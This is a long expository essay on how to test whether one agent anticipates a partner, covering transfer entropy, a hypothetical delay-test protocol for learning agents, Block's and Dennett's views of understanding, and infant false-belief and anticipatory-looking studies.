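With animals and people, it may be impossible to replace one partner with a recording. Researchers then often use cross-correlation, which shifts one player's record in time against the other's to find where the two are most similar. If the agent's moves best match those its partner makes one step later, the agent leads by one step. But the agent could be anticipating the partner, or the partner could be copying the agent, and the records might look the same in both cases.

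*Detection of Anticipatory Dynamics between a Pair of Zebrafish* (2023) describes an attempt to avoid this problem by using a tank divided into two channels joined by a door. When one fish went through the door, the other soon followed. The researchers assumed that the fish that usually went first was setting the course, then checked which fish led as they swam back and forth along the channels.

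In 12 of the 16 recordings, the fish that went through the door first was also ahead along the channel, which suggests ordinary following. In the other four, the fish that followed through the door was ahead along the channel, as though it were anticipating its companion. One of these fish was 3.3 seconds behind at the door but half a second ahead along the channel. In another recording, the same pair showed only ordinary following. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the first fish through the door is in control, or whether it keeps that role throughout a recording.

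In most delay tests, the agent must match its partner's current move, so a successful agent moves at the same time as its partner, not ahead of it. A shared clock would produce the same timing.

### What transfer entropy adds

Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed a measure that takes each player's own history into account. It uses conditional mutual information, which is how much two things reveal about each other once we already know a third. The transfer entropy from partner to agent is:

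T(partner → agent) = I(agent's next move; partner's past moves | agent's past moves)

Transfer entropy measures how much better we can predict the agent's next move when we add the partner's past to the agent's own. If both players alternate between left and right, the mutual information between their moves is 1 bit, but the transfer entropy is zero because each player's own past already predicts its next move perfectly.

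Transfer entropy can exclude a shared cue only if the researchers know about the cue and condition on it. Schreiber applied the measure to the heart rate and breathing of a sleeping patient and found more information passing from heart to breath than the other way. He noted that both could instead be responding to an external trigger.

Transfer entropy can also miss successful anticipation. Once an agent has synchronised with a partner that repeats left, left, right, the agent's own last two moves predict its next one. The partner's past moves add no further information, so the transfer entropy is zero, even if the agent would adjust as soon as the partner did something different.

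When one system anticipates another, transfer entropy can point in the wrong direction. The zebrafish researchers simulated a follower that ran ahead of its driver because of delayed feedback. Information could flow only from driver to follower, but the calculated transfer entropy was larger from follower to driver. Two other statistical methods gave the same wrong result, and all three also identified the leading fish as the source in the recordings that suggested anticipation.

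This probably happens because researchers have to round measurements into a few categories and use a short history. The follower's position reflects details of the driver's past that the rounded record has lost, so including it improves the forecast of the driver. The zebrafish paper cites a simulation in which transfer entropy gave the correct direction only when the data were precise enough.

Combinations of moves cause a different problem, which *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) illustrates with examples that translate easily into a game. Suppose the partner tosses a coin at each step to choose left or right. The agent reverses direction if the partner has just gone right and otherwise repeats its own last move. Either player's last move alone predicts the agent's next move no better than chance, but the two together determine it. The transfer entropy from partner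 to agent is 1 bit, but James and colleagues argue that this bit can't be attributed to the partner alone.

An agent might instead have two partners that each choose their moves by tossing a coin, and go right only when the partners' last moves differed. The transfer entropy from each partner to the agent is then zero, although together the partners completely determine the agent's moves.

Transfer entropy is also hard to estimate. *Information-theoretic analysis of the directional influence between cellular processes* (2017) warns that standard methods that sort data into bins give values above zero even for unrelated signals. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with their length. For four positions, the zebrafish researchers count 1,024 combinations with a history of four steps and 262,144 with eight, far more than the frames in a recording.

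*Criticality and Chaos in Auditory and Vestibular Sensing* (2023) suggests checking that the transfer entropy from response to stimulus is zero in stimulus-response experiments. This check applies to a recorded partner because the agent cannot affect the recording. But if the agent anticipates the recording, the check may fail for the same reason that the direction came out wrong in the zebrafish simulation.

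*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) describes transfer entropy as a measure of correlation, not of direct effect. It recommends establishing which variables have a causal influence before using transfer entropy to study how much information they provide. For a delay test, this means changing the partner before calculating anything from the recordings.

### Fixed habits and private conventions

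If a partner that repeats left, left, right switches midway to right, right, left, an agent that always goes left drops from a score of two-thirds to one-third and stays there. An agent that keeps track of its partner can recover.

The change in the partner's behaviour must make the agent's habit fail at the delay being tested. Suppose an agent copies the last move it saw, and its partner changes from repeating itself 90% of the time to switching 90% of the time. At a delay of two steps, copying still works 82% of the time, because two switches cancel out. At three steps, the agent's score drops from 76% to 24%.

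If an agent doesn't recover, it may still have had an accurate model of how its partner used to behave. Some agents have no memory and can't adjust within an episode. Others, unlike Mon-Williams and colleagues' Overcooked agents, have never met a partner that changed.

Two agents that train together can also develop a private convention, such as always travelling clockwise. Pairing each with unfamiliar partners will expose this, unless those partners have learned the same convention. That could easily happen if the experimenters trained them the same way, so some of the unfamiliar partners should be programs with known behaviour.

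An agent may also fail with strangers because it has a detailed model of its original partner. It is therefore worth recording how its score changes during the episode. If the agent starts at chance with a stranger and gradually improves, it is probably learning how that stranger behaves.

### A worked protocol

The following protocol is hypothetical. An agent and its partner each move along their own row of 12 squares. At every step, each moves one square left or right, and the agent earns a point if both go the same way. The ends of each row join up, because a player at the end of an ordinary row could only turn back, which would make its moves easier to predict.

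The agent has a memory and trains with various programmed partners. Some tend to repeat their last move, some tend to switch, and some follow the cycle left, left, right. In half the episodes, the partner changes its pattern midway. The experimenters train ten agents at each delay of 1, 2, 3 and 5 steps, then test each agent for 200 episodes of 100 steps with every type of partner. One partner chooses left or right at random with equal probability, so any score reliably above 50% against it indicates a leak or a fault in the program.

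The main measure is the match rate, excluding the first ten steps, when the agent has seen little of its partner. The experimenters also calculate the mutual information between the players' moves. To find the chance level, they pair the agent's actions with the partner's moves from other episodes. For an agent that always goes left, for example, the chance level against the three-step cycle is well above 50%.

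The partner's program determines the best achievable score, which is 82% at a delay of two steps for a partner that repeats itself 90% of the time. If chance is 50%, an agent that scores 74% has gained 24 of the 32 points available above chance, or three-quarters. An agent that anticipates this partner should score lower as the delay grows, but if a leak kept the true delay at one step, the score could stay at 90%.

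The table gives the scores each explanation predicts, at a delay of two steps unless stated otherwise. For the coin-toss test, the experimenters train a new agent.

| Test | Rival explanation | Score if the rival is right | Score if the agent anticipates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward repeating a coin toss from one step earlier | The true delay is one step | Up to 100% | 50% |
| Start the cycle left, left, right at a random point | The agent counts steps from the start of the episode | 56% | Up to 100% |
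| Play a recording from another episode, in which 90% of moves are repeats | The partner was following the agent | 50% | Up to 82% |
| Change the partner midway from 90% repeats to 90% switches (delay of three steps) | The agent copies out of habit | 76%, then 24% | Up to 76%, then a drop and recovery |
| Introduce a stranger that repeats left, left, right, right from a random point | The agent follows a private routine | 50% | Up to 100% |

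A score below chance can show that an agent is using what it saw of a stranger, but with a rule suited to a different partner. With the stranger in the last row, for example, an agent that copied the last move it saw would score 0%, because this partner always does the opposite of what it did two steps earlier.

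## Does anticipating a partner amount to understanding it?

When a listener supplies "for dinner" before the speaker has said it, the speaker has some reason to feel understood. Fernando and colleagues reason in the same way about agents with a two-step delay. We can set out their argument in four steps:

1. The agent's actions fit its partner's moves but come too early to be reactions to them.
2. An agent that does this reliably is anticipating its partner.
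3. An agent that anticipates its partner has correct expectations about what the partner will do next.
4. Having correct expectations about what someone will do next is one sense of understanding them.

The third step relies on the qualification that the agent anticipates only in an "implicit" sense. A simulated follower that keeps level with its driver through a coupling has no expectations in the ordinary sense. If its movements count as implicit expectations just because they fit what the driver is about to do, the third step is true by definition. But the fourth step then implies that fitting someone's behaviour in advance is a kind of understanding, which is hard to accept. If an expectation must instead represent the partner's next move, the fourth step becomes more plausible, but timing alone no longer establishes the third.

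Their other qualification, "one sense", keeps the conclusion modest. Elsewhere in the paper, they say people want others to understand their values, goals, policies and models of the world. A delay test bears directly only on the part of the policy that determines the next few moves.

Fernando and colleagues are also describing how a speaker can know that someone has understood, rather than what understanding is. Among people, finishing a speaker's sentence is good evidence of understanding, because a person who can do it can usually also explain why the speaker was asking, and accept or decline the request. We can't assume the same of a network that observes four numbers and chooses among three moves.

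### Could a list of answers pass?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block considered whether a machine that could respond sensibly to anything would have to be intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which at least one side always makes sense. The list would be enormous but finite. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person replies, the machine searches again for conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

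The machine could reply just as Block's Aunt Bertha would, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote them.

A similar list could pass a delay test by giving the best action for every possible history. Suppose the partner moves left or right for 100 steps and the delay is two steps. Before the last step, the agent has seen 98 moves, which could form about 3 × 10²⁹ different sequences. No network could store a separate answer for each sequence, so a network that does well on new histories must be using something the histories have in common. But if the partner repeats a short cycle, a list with three entries is enough.

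Block argues that some processes, such as looking up every answer in a list, rule out intelligence, but he doesn't require intelligent beings to think as we do. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but had very different mental processes. He contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Michael Dummett, who would credit a robot that behaved like a speaker with "implicit knowledge" of the language, whatever was happening inside it. On Dummett's view, we could easily say that a policy implicitly understands its partner, whereas Block would first need to know how the policy produces its actions.

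Block's argument applies less directly to agents that learn. Critics might object that, by his reasoning, any machine's intelligence would belong to its designers. He replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, whereas a programmer thought of every pun his imaginary machine makes. Nobody wrote the moves of the agents on the circular track, so their success doesn't merely reflect a programmer's knowledge of the partner. But training could still have produced something as simple as a lookup table. Block admits that he can't say exactly what "richness" of processing intelligence requires.

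He also describes a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only relaying each one's moves to the other. Agents that learn by imitating people raise a similar doubt. If a Melee agent trained on recorded human games blocks an attack sooner than it could have reacted to it, the agent may be copying a decision made by a human player who understood their opponent.

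### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Researchers have had a similar argument about infants and animals, which can't explain their predictions. Suppose an infant sees a woman put a ball in a box and leave the room, and someone else then moves the ball to a basket. If the infant expects her to look in the box when she returns, it may understand that she falsely believes the ball is still there. Or it may have learned only that people look for things where they last saw them, which would lead to the same prediction.

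A sceptic can suggest a rule of this kind for any single test. But attributing a belief supports many predictions. Someone who knows that the woman thinks the ball is in the box can predict where she will look, what she will say if asked, and that she will be surprised when she opens the box. Rules about behaviour would have to cover each of these separately. Researchers can therefore distinguish the two explanations only by testing a variety of situations, including some for which the infant or animal has had no chance to learn a rule.

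In a 2011 study, Senju and colleagues let 18-month-olds try on either an ordinary blindfold or one that looked the same but was see-through, then showed them someone wearing it while an object moved. The infants had never seen how people behave after wearing these blindfolds, so they had to use their own experience to work out what the person could see. Only infants who had tried the ordinary blindfold looked in anticipation as though the person had not seen the object move.

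### Looking ahead of someone with a false belief

The blindfold study used anticipatory looking, which is the closest precedent for the delay test. In the usual method, researchers watch where participants look as an agent returns to fetch an object, instead of asking them a question (Kulke, 2018). Participants who take account of the agent's belief should look, before the agent acts, at where the agent thinks the object is, even if the object has moved.

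Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported in 2007 that two-year-olds did this. Other researchers found similar results in older children, adults, apes and monkeys. Zimmer reviews this work in a doctoral dissertation and describes how such findings challenged the consensus that children come to understand beliefs at around age four.

Many attempts to repeat the experiments then failed. Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022) tested 185 children at ages two, three and four using a later version of the task. At every age, the children looked no more often than chance at the place where the agent's false belief would lead it. Kulke and Rakoczy (2018) reviewed 65 studies, including 36 that used anticipatory looking. Failures and partial successes together outnumbered full successes.

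Many participants didn't look ahead even in the warm-up trials, where the agent went to the object and no false belief was involved. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), co-written by some of the original researchers, concludes that the method doesn't reliably get two-year-olds to predict actions, so it can't show whether they understand false beliefs.

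Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried four times to reproduce findings with infants. They suggested that the tasks that replicate may be those that participants can solve by tracking whether someone knows something, without working out what that person falsely believes.

ManyBabies 2, a large group of laboratories that includes researchers from both sides of the dispute, therefore began with this simpler distinction. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis et al., 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

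Participants watched a cartoon in which a bear chased a mouse through a forked tunnel. The mouse hid in a box at one of the two exits, and the bear followed. In two pilot studies, 68% and 69% of toddlers' first looks went to the correct exit while the bear was still out of sight.

In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear saw this. In the ignorance condition, the bear was outside the door and didn't see the mouse hide in either box. The bear then entered the tunnel, and the picture froze for four seconds. Since the bear never came out, viewers could not have been reacting to its choice of exit. In the warm-up trials, where it did come out, the researchers counted looks up to 120 ms after it reappeared, a cautious estimate of how soon the eyes could react.

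Participants who kept track of what the bear knew should have looked more at the mouse's exit in the knowledge condition. The table shows the shares implied by the study's statistical models for the first test trial.

| Group | Measure | Bear knew where the mouse was | Bear didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | First looks to the mouse's exit | 62% | 40% |
| Adults | Looking time at the mouse's exit | 58% | 38% |
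| Toddlers | First looks to the mouse's exit | 57% | 69% |
| Toddlers | Looking time at the mouse's exit | 56% | 66% |

Adults behaved broadly as predicted, but toddlers showed the opposite pattern. The evidence for a difference in toddlers' looking time was strong, as the data were 21 times more likely under a model that included the difference than under one that left it out. For their first looks, this ratio was only 2.4, which is inconclusive.

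The ignorance condition shows that the toddlers may just have been looking towards the mouse. Without that condition, their looks would have seemed to reflect what the bear knew, because in the knowledge condition the toddlers looked early and, more often than not, at the correct exit. An artificial agent could pass a delay test in a similar way, by tracking the object its partner wants and ignoring whether the partner knows where that object is.

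Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether toddlers can tell knowledge from ignorance. The test cartoons were more complicated than the warm-up ones, and Zimmer reports that toddlers switched their gaze between the bear and the mouse about half as often as adults while the mouse was moving. The toddlers may therefore have missed what the bear saw. The bear's back also stayed visible when it was outside, so toddlers may not have realised that the bear couldn't see.

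The adults' results aren't a perfect sign of understanding either. If the bear doesn't know where the mouse is, it should be equally likely to choose either exit, but adults looked more at the wrong one. They may have been using a simple rule that ignorance leads to mistakes. The study also didn't test false beliefs, which the group plans to do next.

Even a well-timed look can mean several things. In one part of *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, 18-month-olds looked ahead to where an object really was, to the same extent whether the agent's belief was true or false. The researchers took these looks as evidence that the infants remembered the object's location, not as predictions about the agent. More generally, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* points out that infants who look longer at one thing than another may be surprised, interested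 or confused, or may prefer it, and that researchers can rarely tell which.

### Understanding without anticipating

Someone can also understand a partner without being able to anticipate it. If an opponent decides every move by tossing a fair coin, a player who knows this knows everything about the opponent's policy, but still matches only half the moves on average. Her knowledge would show in how much she values different information. If each match were worth a point, she would trade up to half a point to see the current toss before she moves, but nothing to see the opponent's past moves, because they don't help her predict the next one.

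A slow observer may fail to anticipate even a predictable partner because it has too little time. A chess commentator who needs several minutes to work out a player's plan would fail any test that required an answer within a second. Experimenters can separate knowledge from speed by pausing a recording just before the partner moves and giving the observer as long as it needs.

Another problem may be that infants' eye movements are immature. The nine-month-olds in the object-memory study didn't look ahead systematically, which the researchers attribute to their age. But changes in the infants' pupil size suggested that the agent's perspective had influenced their memory of where the object was.

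People sometimes understand an action only after it happens. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) mentions the O. Henry story in which a man sells his watch to buy combs for his wife, unaware that she has sold her hair. A reader may not predict this but can still understand exactly why both of them acted as they did. In Woo's experiments with 118 toddlers, 15-month-olds appeared to judge agents by their intentions, even when a false belief had prevented a good outcome, and they didn't have to predict anything to do so.

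These cases mean that an agent can fail a delay test and still understand its partner. They don't contradict Fernando and colleagues, who claim only that correct anticipation is one way to show understanding.

### Surprise as a sign of another mind

In their 2011 work on perceptual crossing, Lenay and colleagues suggested that we recognise another person by a mixture of regularity and surprise. The interaction is regular enough for us to start anticipating what the other person will do, but they keep doing things we didn't expect. By this standard, a partner we could anticipate perfectly would seem more like an object, even though it would be the easiest partner to understand if understanding were only prediction.

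Fernando and colleagues mention an observation by Daniel Stern that fits this idea. In their first months, infants pay most attention to events that follow predictably from their own movements. After about three months, they become more interested in the less reliable responses of other people.

Surprise alone isn't enough, since the agents that Fernando and colleagues rewarded for curiosity also found surprise among inanimate objects. This doesn't refute Lenay and colleagues, who also require regularity and were describing how people experience an interaction. Their criterion is also about recognising that another mind is present, which we can do without understanding what the other person thinks.

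Lenay and Stewart argue that this recognition may depend on taking part. When two people catch each other's eye, each may already have recognised the other as a person, or the recognition may come from their looks meeting. If the second account is right, we shouldn't expect to explain recognition by studying one person's judgements of a scene. A delay test involves a live interaction, but it measures only how well one participant's actions fit the other's.

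### What else would an agent have to do?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives prediction a larger role. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we predict something's behaviour by treating it as an agent that has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. On his view, to have beliefs is to be reliably predictable in this way across a wide range of situations. Attributing beliefs to a partner is then a way of predicting it, and there is no hidden fact beyond that to get right.

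Anticipation supports Fernando and colleagues' argument only if the agent predicts its partner in the right way and in enough situations. Someone can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without attributing any beliefs to it, and an agent can likewise learn its partner's cycle of left, left, right without modelling what the partner wants or knows. To show that it understands its partner, the agent would need to expect different behaviour when the partner wanted something else or had different information.

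Other accounts allow for degrees of understanding. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose that children come to understand beliefs in two stages. Infants and toddlers first show a practical understanding by responding appropriately to a misinformed person they are interacting with. At preschool age, children begin to reflect on what a misinformed person thinks. They can then see that beliefs may misrepresent the world, and work out what someone did, will do or would do in an imagined situation.

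Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) studied behaviour of the first kind by asking whether infants help before an adult makes a mistake, and not only afterwards. Zimmer counts their study among those in which toddlers adjusted their behaviour to an adult's beliefs. The ManyBabies toddlers, by contrast, watched a cartoon and couldn't help the bear. If Moll and colleagues are right that early understanding begins in interaction, watching a cartoon may have been a poor setting to look for it.

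The accounts differ on which further abilities an agent would need. The invitation to dinner illustrates three. A listener who can transfer her understanding to new situations could also predict what the speaker will do if the restaurant is closed. If she can explain his behaviour, she could say why he is inviting her. If she responds to reasons, she would stop expecting "for dinner" once she learned that he had already eaten.

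| Account | Transfer to new situations | Explanation | Response to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando and colleagues' "one sense" | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Dennett's intentional stance | Needed, across a wide range | Not needed | Needed |
| Moll and colleagues' practical stage | Needed within interactions | Not needed | Needed when responding to a misinformed partner |
| Moll and colleagues' reflective stage | Needed, including imagined situations | Needed | Needed |
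| Block's view, extended to partners | Evidence only | Evidence only | Evidence only |

Block's row differs because a long enough list could contain suitable answers to any finite set of tests, including requests for an explanation. A defender of Dennett could reply that nobody could build such a list, so an agent that passed enough varied tests would have to be doing more than looking up answers. In practice, both would want to test the agent in situations it hasn't trained on.

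An experimenter could adapt the blindfold study for this purpose. Suppose a partner fetches food from one of two boxes, and an agent with a two-step delay earns a point for turning towards the same box at the same moment. During training, the food sometimes moves to the other box, either while the partner is watching or while the partner's back is turned. The agent also explores on its own and finds that it can see through red screens but not blue ones.

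In the test, the partner faces the boxes from behind a screen while the food moves. An agent that has learned only what partners do after turning their backs will expect this partner to go to the new box whatever the colour of the screen, because the partner is facing the boxes. An agent that works out what its partner has seen will expect the partner to go to the new box if the screen is red and the old box if it is blue.
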